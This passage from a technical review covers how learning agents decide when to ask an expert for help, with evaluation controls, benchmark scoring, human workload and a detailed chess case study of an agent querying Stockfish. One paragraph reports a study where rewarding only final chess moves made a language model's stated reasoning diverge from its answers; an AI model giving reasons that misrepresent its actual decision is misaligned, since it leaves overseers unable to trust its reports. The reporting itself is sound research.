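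In tests without the expert, the learner averaged 64.1% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 59.2% for reinforcement learning alone. A constant 2% chance of receiving each answer gave the same total amount of help but led to 59.7%. Withdrawing help more slowly led to 62.8%, and withdrawing it faster led to 59.8%. Timing therefore mattered, and early help was the most useful. If the learner asks equally often throughout a run of 300 steps, it receives almost half of its answers in the first ten. The system decides whether to pass on an answer after the expert has produced it, so a builder who pays per answer could avoid paying for unused ones by drawing the random number before calling the expert.

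The choice of expert also mattered. When Song and colleagues used copies of the learner's own starting model as experts, the average was 58.9%, slightly worse than with no expert. Using a different model of similar size (8 billion parameters) raised it to 60.7%, perhaps because that model's strengths and mistakes differed from the learner's.

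## Testing whether the questions earned their cost

A learner that does well after asking an expert for help might have done just as well with help at arbitrary times, more recordings or more practice. Testing each possibility requires a separate comparison, and many of the experiments described so far lack at least one.

### Four comparisons

| Compare the learner with | Keep equal | Explanation to rule out |
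|---|---|---|
| A learner that asks at random moments | Number and length of answers | The answers helped, but their timing didn't matter |
| A learner trained on recordings made in advance | Expert time | Any extra expert data would have helped as much |
| A learner that practises longer without an expert | Total cost | More experience would have helped as much |
| The same learner with the expert absent | Test tasks | The expert is solving the task, and the learner has learned little |

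The random learner should also spread its questions over training in the same way as the learner it is compared with. If one learner asks most of its questions in the first tenth of training and the other asks at a constant rate, the comparison can't separate the effect of which states they ask about from the effect of when they ask. A builder can count the other learner's questions in each block of 1,000 steps and give the random learner the same number per block.

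*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the same principle to several agents that share one person's attention. One rule takes the next question from the unresolved task with the largest weight. Another rule picks the task at random but is otherwise identical, so the difference between their results measures only the value of ordering tasks by weight.

For the comparison with recordings, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, gave robots the same number of extra training attempts in two forms. The robots received either 100 more demonstrations or 100 attempts in which an operator took over when necessary. Average success without help on eight tasks was 25.6% before the extra training, 58.3% with the demonstrations and 93.9% with the corrections. Two simulated tasks also show how much it helped to retrain the policy between rounds of corrections:

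| Training | Move strawberries | Open fridge, pick up radio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| 100 more demonstrations | 55.6% | 30.4% |
| 100 corrected attempts in one batch | 89.2% | 80.0% |
| 100 corrected attempts in four rounds | 92.8% | 90.0% |

Most of the gain came from correcting the learner in states it had reached itself. Retraining between rounds added 3.6 and 10 points, and the larger figure is uncertain because the single-batch result varied by about 15 points between evaluation seeds. The same number of attempts can take different amounts of human time, because an operator steers throughout a demonstration but has to watch a whole attempt to correct part of it. Ai and colleagues did not measure total operator time.

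In their ring-threading experiment, Hoque and colleagues gave the cloned policy about as many extra recorded steps as the human supplied, on average, to the interactive methods. The cloned policy and SafeDAgger each succeeded in 24 of 100 tests, so SafeDAgger's questions helped no more than extra recordings did.

The final test should exclude the expert, because a robot that has learned less can still score higher when it has help. In the same experiment, SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 tests with help and LazyDAgger in 11, but without help LazyDAgger succeeded twice as often as SafeDAgger.

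To compare asking the expert with extra practice, the builder has to convert expert time into robot time. Suppose 200 answers take the technician 10 seconds each, or 33 minutes, and an hour of the technician's time costs four times as much as an hour of the robot's. The learner without an expert should then get 2.2 more hours of practice, which is 40,000 steps at five steps a second. This comparison only works for a learner that receives a reward, since a cloning program can't learn from practice alone.

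### SPARQ and the random learner that did as well

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SPARQ in September 2025. It is a rule for asking when learning has stalled:

1. The learner proposes an action and estimates its recent progress, for example from its average reward or its distance to the goal.
2. It considers asking if progress has worsened by more than a threshold, or if nothing has improved for a set number of steps.
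3. It asks only if some of its budget remains and enough steps have passed since the last question.
4. If it asks, it takes the expert's action. Its training reward then includes a term for the expert's feedback and a deduction for the question.

The test task was to pick up a cube with a simulated robot arm, and a program acted as the expert. Each learner trained for 50,000 steps with soft actor-critic, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Berthelot and colleagues also used.

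| When the learner asks | Success | Share of budget used | Questions per success | Return after deducting questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |

SPARQ reached the same success rate as constant asking with half the questions. But the random learner also matched that rate, with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and a higher return. SPARQ's return was the lowest of the three learners that had an expert. The deduction for asking hardly affects these figures, because each question took off only 0.05 points, and halving the number of questions reduced the deduction by about 0.03 points per success.

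Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task is simple enough for questions to help at almost any moment. The learner receives the cube's two coordinates and chooses two coordinates for the gripper, so a good policy does little more than copy its input. The learner that asked at every step asked only 1.33 questions per success, which implies that attempts usually lasted one or two steps. Such short attempts leave very few steps among which to time a question.

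They argue that SPARQ's real advantage is a low, steady rate of questions, which would spare a human expert from tiring bursts of them. That may matter with people, but this experiment involved no human experts, and a learner that asks at random with a fixed probability also has a steady average rate.

The 61% success rate without an expert also calls for some caution. Its reported spread of 0.49 matches the spread expected from individual successes and failures, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H leave a study with several random seeds to future work, so one unlucky run could explain much of the gap. The learner without an expert also got no extra practice, although simulated steps are easy to generate. The results don't establish that the trained learners could succeed with the expert absent.

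A better test task is one that the learner rarely solves alone but usually solves with good answers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes three to five pieces of necessary information from each programming or database task, and a language-model agent has to ask for them. The benchmark keeps a task only if agents solve it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model solves it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

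### Putting a price on each question

A method that asks more often may also succeed more often, so comparing success rates alone doesn't settle which is better. YRC-Bench, the benchmark that Danesh and colleagues used for their comparison of 23 methods, deducts a price from the reward whenever the expert acts:

rₜ(α) = R(sₜ, aₜ) − α · R̄ · qₜ.

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the ordinary reward, and qₜ is 1 if the expert chose the action and 0 otherwise. R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and the builder chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the penalty for using the expert. At α = 1, an agent that leaves every step to the expert scores about zero, because the penalty at each step equals the expert's average reward.

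For example, suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ = 0.2. Three agents might score as follows:

| Agent | Reward | Questions | Score at α = 1/6 | At α = 1/2 | At α = 1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Asks selectively | 8 | 15 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Always asks | 10 | 50 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Asking constantly is best when α, the penalty for asking, is below about 0.29, and asking selectively is best above that. Since the right penalty differs between users, Danesh and colleagues score each method at six penalties, from 1/6 to 1, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeat the calculation 1,000 times on random samples of 256 episodes per penalty. The area is convenient for ranking methods, but it gives equal weight to penalties that may not apply to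 a particular builder. For a builder who knows the right penalty, the scores at that penalty are more useful.

No method won consistently on this measure across the 19 environments, in a comparison of more than 2,600 trained policies. The score of the rule trained with access to the expert and the test environment is an estimate of the best achievable result. On a robot-arm task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, even the weakest version of this rule scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method. The gap was larger on the other four robot-arm tasks. Ordinary methods came close to the trained rule in only three environments: two grid mazes and a climbing game.

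Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not train a suitably weak copy of the agent for their rehearsals, so the 19 they used are not a neutral sample.

YRC-Bench provides experts only after training, so its scores measure the benefit of help during use, not what an agent learns from the answers. The penalty for asking a question in training applies once, while the improvement lasts for every later episode. Suppose an agent asks 2,000 questions in training, at a penalty of 0.1 points each, and then scores 2 points more per episode than the best alternative. The total penalty is 200 points, which the agent recovers after 100 episodes of use. For a robot that will run thousands of times, even questions with a high penalty may be worthwhile.

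Comparisons also depend on the stopping point, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues describe two ways to set it. A tester can give every method the same number of questions and compare the rewards, or give every method the same number of steps in the environment and compare both the rewards and the number of questions.

Trinh and colleagues avoid setting a price. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of questions that concern something the agent really needs, and *recall*, the share of missing pieces of information that the agent obtains:

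Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and obtains four of five missing pieces of information has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An agent that guesses instead of asking also scores badly, because its recall is low. The measure works when testers have removed the information themselves and therefore know which questions are necessary, but in most training runs nobody knows in advance which states need a label.

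### Minutes, interruptions and mental demand

Luijkx and colleagues timed each kind of answer in an assembly task and compared the total demand on the teacher under three weightings of the answers. When every kind of answer was weighted equally, their own method demanded the most from the teacher, although it still generalised better to unseen tasks. They consider time a more meaningful measure than the amount of data, but note that it leaves out mental effort.

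Interruptions need their own count. In the study where ten people supervised three simulated robots, Hoque and colleagues recorded the following averages over a session of 350 steps:

| Method | Interventions | Human steps | Average time a robot waited, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 26 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | – |

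LazyDAgger required fewer than half as many interventions as SafeDAgger but only 6% fewer human steps, so counting only steps would have missed most of the difference. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than with SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger required about as many interventions as LazyDAgger, but people had to watch all three robots throughout, which Hoque and colleagues suspect was the main difficulty. Waiting time also matters, because a robot can't practise while it waits for an answer.

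The Raw TLX questionnaire is a standard way to measure workload. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, and the score is the average of the six ratings. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a system in which a program does most of the steering by adapting a single human demonstration to each new scene. The person takes over only when the robot is about to fail.

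The human's share of all actions fell to between a ninth and a tenth of its level under standard methods, with similar success. But the workload score fell by only a little over half, from 56.5 to 25.3 on one task and from 81.7 to 38.3 on another, because the person still had to do the work of watching. The study had only ten participants, five of whom also did the tasks on a real robot, but it shows how much a count of human actions can overstate the drop in workload.

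A test with human experts should record at least the expert's total time in minutes (including watching and setting up), the number of interruptions, how long the robot waits, and a workload rating after each session. The order of the methods should vary between participants, since people get better at the task and get tired.

### Why simulated experts flatter a method

Most developers start with simulated experts because supervising hundreds of training runs would take too much of a person's time. But simulated experts are usually more accurate and predictable than people, so a method developed with them may depend on qualities that a human expert lacks.

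*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They mostly stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, much as SPARQ does. The quality of the learner's latest action hardly predicted when they would step in, whereas many simulated experts step in when the learner chooses a poor action.

Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. After a corrective action, the robot was on average 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. Corrections often start from awkward positions, which may explain part of the difference.

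Differences between experts can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two tasks, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from three simulated experts. A program that stepped in when progress stalled, and made imperfect corrections, reproduced the human ranking exactly. A program that reacted to poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, while one that stepped in at random improved the results of HIL-SERL. When the simulated expert was perfect, most methods reached high success rates, so they were hard to tell apart.

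The exact match is encouraging, but it rests on only six methods and four people. The stall-based program was also far from a complete model of human behaviour. It identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted actually happened.

A developer can still use a simulated expert for early tests and then make it less perfect. It could answer a second late, make mistakes on 10% or 20% of questions, and sometimes fail to answer. If the ranking of the methods changes, the developer needs to test them with human experts before choosing a method.

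### Warning signs

Problems are often easiest to spot in the rate of questions over time. In *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask people questions while assisting them, robots using some trained rules asked often at first and less later, as they accumulated context. With other rules, they asked little for long stretches, which spared people interruptions but could leave the robots' uncertainty unresolved. A falling question rate is therefore a good sign only if the agent also fails less often.

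Which states the agent asks about also matters, as in the example of the falling bicycle. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) reports experiments in which asking about such uninformative states led to poor performance.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The query rate never falls | A percentile threshold fixes the rate, the answers are poor, or the learner can't reproduce them | Test the policy on states that already have labels |
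| The query rate is low but failures continue | Confident errors, or a threshold that is too high | Have the expert check a random sample of unqueried states |
| Questions cluster where outcomes are random | The signal measures chance | Label some of these states, retrain, and see whether the signal falls |
| Questions cluster in hopeless states | The learner asks too late | Let the expert take over there and see whether it can recover |
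| Many questions are nearly identical | The learner doesn't take its latest questions into account | Add a minimum gap between questions, or compare each state with those already chosen |
| Random questions work as well | The task is too easy, or the signal carries little information | Repeat the test on a task the learner rarely solves alone |
| Success vanishes without the expert | The learner has learned to rely on help, or tests counted the expert's actions as its own | Block all questions during tests and withdraw help gradually in training |
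| Fewer questions, but no saving in human time | Watching, switching or setting up takes most of the time | Time whole sessions |
| The best method changes with the simulated expert | The methods rely on different assumptions about people | Run a small test with human experts |

Testing the agent without the expert requires no extra training, so a builder can do it after every round. If success with help rises from round to round while success without help stays flat, the builder can stop requesting answers and look for the cause before the budget runs out.

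## A worked case: a chess agent that asks Stockfish

In the master's thesis *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations* (Chalmers University of Technology), Rajamäe (2026) trained a chess program that learns by playing against itself and asks the engine Stockfish for a move when it is uncertain. With about 1.2 million answers from Stockfish, the program won at least 65% of its games against a version that never asked, yet the two had almost the same rating against other opponents. The thesis gives enough detail to trace where many of the answers lost their effect.

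### Why chess suits the experiment

Stockfish plays far better than any person and answers in a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can ask it a great many questions. Reward is much scarcer. Games in Rajamäe's training runs lasted about 120 moves, counting both sides, and each produced a single reward: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. It is hard to tell from that result whether any particular move was good. Rajamäe estimates from AlphaZero's published learning curve that AlphaZero, the best-known program of this kind, needed 6.3 million games to pass the rating of Magnus Carlsen, then world champion.

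Chess also offers a way to price a single move. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The *centipawn loss* of a move a is

loss(a) = v(a_E) − v(a),

where v is Stockfish's score for a move and a_E is the move Stockfish prefers. If the best move scores +80 and the agent's move scores −40, the loss is 120, a little more than a pawn. Rajamäe counts a forced checkmate as 1,000 centipawns for or against, and keeps every loss between 0 and 1,000.

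The same loss does more harm in a level game than in one that is nearly won. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a conversion from the chess site Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · centipawns)).

Falling from +300 to 0 lowers the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, but falling from +900 to +600 lowers it by only 6.

### Search as an expert inside the learner

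Programs like AlphaZero use a neural network with two outputs. The *prior* gives each legal move a probability before any calculation, and the *value* estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches through a few hundred continuations, starting with moves the prior favours. It uses the value output to judge the position at the end of each one.
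2. The search turns these judgments into new probabilities for the moves, and the program plays one of them.
3. After the game, the prior trains to predict the search's probabilities, and the value output trains to predict the result.
4. The updated network guides the next search.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a network that favours winning a pawn. The search finds that this allows a dangerous reply and shifts its effort to a safer move. The network learns from that shift without being told which move is right.

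*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named this arrangement Expert Iteration. The slow search is the expert, and the fast network is an apprentice that learns from it. If the system keeps all its old data and the expert stops improving, the method becomes DAgger. In self-play, the search already labels every position the program visits, so Stockfish is a second expert, and its answers help only where they are better than the search's.

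Anthony and his co-authors tested the idea on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They trained one network on the single move the search chose and another on the search's probabilities for all moves. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger, an expected score of about 57% against the first. Confusing two nearly equal moves hardly raises the second network's loss, so training can focus on decisions that matter more. A chess agent trained only on Stockfish's top move could miss this benefit.

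The apprentice also improves the expert. Search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against plain search, whereas doubling the amount of plain search raised the win rate to only 56%. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Leela's training in the same terms. Its early experiments suggest that the strength of the search matters far more to the apprentice than the type of network guiding the search.

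### When the agent asks

Rajamäe's agent explores 256 continuations before each move in training, then computes the variance of the values returned by the continuations that start with its chosen move. Suppose four continuations return 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.4 and the variance is 0.005. If they return 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.7, the average is still 0.4 but the variance is 0.335, because one of the four lines loses.

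The agent ignores the variance below the other moves. In a position with one good move and ten blunders, the variance across all moves would be high even if the agent knew what to play. Rajamäe also ruled out entropy, which is high whenever many moves are about equally good, as in the opening. Return variance doesn't need an ensemble, since the search only has to store one extra number for each move.

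To set the threshold, Rajamäe uses ARLD's percentile rule with a window of 500 values and a target of 5%.

For each query, Stockfish examines at most 100,000 positions and returns the single best move it found, which the agent plays. The agent then has to follow up on that move by itself, whereas ARLD's expert stayed in control for several steps.

Stockfish could just as well have returned a score for the position. Rajamäe asked only for moves because the method was meant to work with human experts too, and a good player can name a strong move more easily than score a position.

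### Two uses for one move

One version of the agent corrects the search's probabilities before the prior trains on them. Let p be the probability of the search's favourite move and q that of Stockfish's move. If they are different moves, the system raises q to p and then divides every probability by 1 + p − q, so that the total is 1 again. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the divisor is 1.5:

| Move | Search's probability | Corrected target |
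|---|---|---|
| Search's favourite | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stockfish's move | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All others together | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Giving Stockfish's move a probability of 1 would be simpler, but it would discard the search's information about the other moves. The correction is mild because it raises Stockfish's move at most to a tie with the search's top move. Even if the search gave its top move 0.99 and Stockfish's move 0.001, both would end up at about 0.5.

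The system stores the corrected examples separately and uses them to fill 256 of the 2,048 places in each training batch. Over 20,000 batches, it uses each answer about four times on average. It repeats the search each time it uses an answer, so the target stays current as the agent changes.

In the other version, a second network called a *discriminator* learns to tell Stockfish's moves from the agent's. During the search, the system adds 0.2 times the discriminator's score to the prior's score for each move, then converts the sums to probabilities. This lowers the ranking of moves that look unlike Stockfish's, by an average of 3.25 places among about 25 legal moves. The builder can leave the discriminator on or switch it off when the trained agent plays.

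Neither version directly trains the value output on the positions where the agent asked Stockfish, which are roughly the most uncertain 5%. Rajamäe left the value out of the version with corrected targets because the stored result of an old game may no longer fit the way the agent plays. The other version uses these positions to train only the discriminator.

### What the questions cost and what they bought

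Rajamäe trained each version once, along with a baseline that learned only from self-play. In the tournament, each agent played 200 games against the baseline at each of three late points in training.

| | Self-play only | Corrected targets | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play positions | 20.48 million | 20.48 million | 20.48 million |
| Queries | 0 | 1,206,000 | 1,154,129 |
| Share of positions with a query | 0% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
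| Training time | 11 h 25 min | 19 h 34 min | 21 h 53 min |
| Wins against the baseline | – | 65.5–70.0% | 75.0–78.0% |
| Lichess rating | 1195 | 1187 | 1198 |

The query share exceeded its 5% target because uncertainty rose during training, and a threshold based on past values lags behind a rising signal. Training took 70% to 90% longer, partly because games had to wait for Stockfish and the discriminator added computation. The runs used different rented machines, so the times are only a rough guide.

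With the discriminator switched off during play, the same trained agent won 67.5% to 71.0% of its games, so some of its advantage came from help during play rather than from what the network had learned.

The Lichess ratings are harder to reconcile with the tournament. At the last checkpoint, the tournament scores correspond to leads over the baseline of about 125 Elo points for corrected targets and 200 for the discriminator. Against other programs on Lichess, the differences were −8 and +3 points. Each rating has a reported deviation of about 45 points, so a difference between two of them could easily be off by 100, but a lead of 200 should have shown up. All three agents came from the same training program and probably share weaknesses, so the agents that asked Stockfish may have learned to exploit mistakes that other opponents seldom make.

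The three checkpoints agree well, but they come from the same training runs. They say nothing about how much a second run would differ.

### Where the answers lost their effect

Rajamäe then had each trained agent play 1,000 games against itself and used Stockfish to evaluate every move. The table gives the average centipawn loss of the move the agent played after searching and of the move its prior ranked highest before the search. It compares the 50% of positions with the lowest return variance to the 5% with the highest.

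| Agent | Calmest half: played | Calmest half: prior | Most uncertain 5%: played | Most uncertain 5%: prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 67.6 | 78.4 | 202.0 | 194.7 |
| Corrected targets | 49.7 | 59.0 | 210.2 | 183.3 |
| Discriminator on | 43.8 | 56.3 | 194.1 | 189.0 |
| Discriminator off | 43.7 | 55.8 | 189.6 | 194.9 |

High variance did coincide with larger mistakes. For every agent, the average loss in the most uncertain positions was three to four times as large as in the half of positions with the lowest variance.

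In calm positions, searching improved on the prior, and the agents that had asked Stockfish lost fewer centipawns than the baseline. In the most uncertain positions, searching made the average move worse for three of the four agents. The problem was clearest with corrected targets. The prior's favourite move lost 183 centipawns, compared with 195 for the baseline, so some of Stockfish's advice seems to have reached the network. But the move the agent played after searching lost 210, compared with the baseline's 202.

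Rajamäe's explanation is that the value estimate overrules the prior. The search's final probability for a move is proportional to

exp[h(a) + (50 + N) · q(a)],

where h(a) is the prior's score for the move, q(a) is the average value found below it, and N is the number of times the search tried the most-visited move. In these test games the search explored 2,048 continuations per move, which by the thesis's scheme brings N to more than 300 and the multiplier close to 400. Suppose the prior considers Stockfish's move ten times as likely as another. The search still prefers the other move if its average value is just 0.006 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1.

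Such small differences may be real in calm positions, but in uncertain ones they are often noise. If 300 independent values have a variance of 0.3, chance alone shifts their average by about 0.03, five times the difference needed to overturn the prior. The agent asked for Stockfish's advice in uncertain positions, but that advice went into the prior, which had the least influence there.

The lack of value training on queried positions may have made this worse, but it cannot be the main cause, because the baseline trained on all its positions and had the same weakness. Measuring in centipawns may also exaggerate the harm, since losing 300 centipawns when ahead by 900 barely changes the chance of winning.

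As a remedy, Rajamäe suggests giving the expert more weight as uncertainty rises. Another is to penalise the network when its value estimate drops after a move by Stockfish. If the agent values a position at 0.3 before the expert's move and 0.1 after it, at least one of those estimates is probably wrong, since a best move shouldn't make the position worse. The penalty would train the agent's value estimates using only the moves Stockfish provides.

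### The two missing comparisons

The experiment cannot show that asking in uncertain positions was better than asking at random, because it did not include that comparison. Rajamäe argues, plausibly, that random questions would waste the expert's time on positions with an obvious answer, such as a checkmate in one move. But in earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, random questions brought most of the benefit. The agent also may not learn much from a single label, even in a position where it errs badly.

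The baseline also got no extra self-play to make up for the resources used by the questions, as Rajamäe acknowledges. The fair amount depends on whether the builder matches positions or training time. Matching positions would add about 1.2 million, or 6%. Matching training time, at the baseline's speed, would add about 14.6 million positions (71%) for the eight extra hours that corrected targets took, and about 18.8 million for the ten and a half extra hours that the discriminator took.

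Extra self-play could have made a large difference, because these agents were still far from the limit of what the method can achieve. Each run amounted to roughly 175,000 games. Braun completed 3.25 million games in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors and no outside expert. The resulting program reached 3,251 Elo with 100,000 searches per move, on a scale based on an older version of Stockfish that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings.

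Another experiment could test how much of the benefit comes from the choice of position and how much from Stockfish's answer. The system could save its most uncertain positions and start new self-play games from them without querying Stockfish. Braun started about half of the training games from saved positions with unexplored alternatives. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that Go-Exploit, an earlier restart method, learned from fewer games than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a small board. If restarts helped Rajamäe's agent as much as queries did, the benefit would have come from extra practice in difficult positions.

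### Labelling every position

When an expert answers as quickly as Stockfish, a builder can also skip the query policy and have the expert label every position. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games, which contain about 530 million different positions, and had Stockfish score every legal move in each one. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion scores took 8,864 days of computing, spread over many processors. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict the scores and then played the move with the highest predicted score, without any search.

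The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It remained weaker than its expert, the version of Stockfish that supplied the labels, which scored 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to make a network much stronger than its expert. Self-play doesn't have this limit, because the search improves along with the network.

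Their experiments also bear on Rajamäe's decision to ask only for moves. They trained three small networks on 40 million examples each, with different labels:

| What Stockfish supplies | Strength relative to best-move labels |
|---|---|
| Best move in the position | 0 |
| Score of the position | +264 Elo |
| Score of one possible move | +252 Elo |

With equal amounts of data, networks trained on scores were rated about 250 Elo points higher than networks trained on best moves. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that training only on best moves works less well because the data doesn't show how the alternatives turn out. The networks trained on scores also compare every legal move before playing, which may explain part of the lead. Still, the result fits the centipawn tables. For an agent whose weak point is its value estimates, a score from Stockfish would probably have been more useful than a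 move.

### Language models with an engine for a teacher

A language model can talk about chess before it can play. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) rewarded models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with an estimated winning chance for each move they proposed. The estimates came from the large network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's scores. This graded reward usually worked better than a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for anything else, which failed completely for two of the three models. Even so, all three models stalled at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. They could not work out what the board would look like after a few moves, and rewards alone did not teach them to do so.

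Explanations can supply some of that missing knowledge. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen et al., 2026), Stockfish found the best line in each puzzle, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash explained it as if it were discovering the solution. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 40.9% of test puzzles after training on the explanations, and 48.1% after further training with a reward for finding Stockfish's move. Gemini solved 40.8% without Stockfish's help. The smaller model beat that score, but it learned from explanations that Gemini wrote after seeing Stockfish's solutions.

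Rewarding only the final move has a side effect. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model list its candidate moves and their winning chances before it answered, then checked these claims against Stockfish.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Best move found | Average error in stated winning chances | Answer agrees with its own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
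| Plus reward for the final move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Plus reward for correct claims too | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

The model found just as many best moves when its reasoning also had to be correct. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports a similar result from changing the training examples. A model first trained to name the best move later played well, but gave reasons that did not match its moves. Training on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, with reasons that matched the moves.

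QUEEN, a language model from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), is the closest system to a learner that asks for help. It proposes three moves in each training position. If all three lower the expected win rate by at least 10%, Stockfish's move replaces the worst of them. QUEEN then analyses the position after each move, another language model merges the analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN trains on the result. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2071 and 2201 in the same test.

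Stockfish has to check the candidates in every training position to determine whether a correction is needed, so this rule saves no engine time. It does limit how much of the training data comes from outside the learner. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test QUEEN without the replacements, so the effect of the replacements is unknown. QUEEN also contains a frozen copy of a Leela network that plays better than QUEEN does, which gave it a much better start than the other language models.

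The same test is a reason to be cautious about puzzle results. The model from Tang and colleagues solved nearly half of its puzzles but lost all 32 of its full games. A puzzle guarantees that a winning move exists, but most positions in a full game have none, and one blunder can lose the game after forty good moves.

### What a human expert would change

A strong player who needed ten seconds per answer would take about 3,350 hours to answer 1.2 million questions, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Rajamäe calls the number of queries exaggerated and chose it to make any effect easy to see. The agent plays many games at once, and each game pauses until its answer arrives. With a human expert, training would need a system that sets the position aside and continues with other games.

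The signal depends on a perfect simulator. A chess program can explore thousands of continuations because it can compute exactly what every move does to the board. A robot arm would first have to learn a model of the cup, the table and its own gripper, and the variance of its imagined outcomes would include that model's errors. The robot's builder also couldn't easily repeat the diagnosis, because the centipawn tables required an expert to score every move in thousands of games, including moves the agent hadn't asked about in training.

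Even the query rule would need to change. Suppose a grandmaster agreed to answer 1,000 questions during a run of 21.7 million positions, or one in 21,700. A window of the last 500 values cannot identify positions that rare. Even if the agent asked only when its uncertainty exceeded all 500, it would ask about once every 501 positions, or 43,000 times in total. It would use up its 1,000 questions in the first 3% of training, while it was still learning basics such as not giving away its queen.
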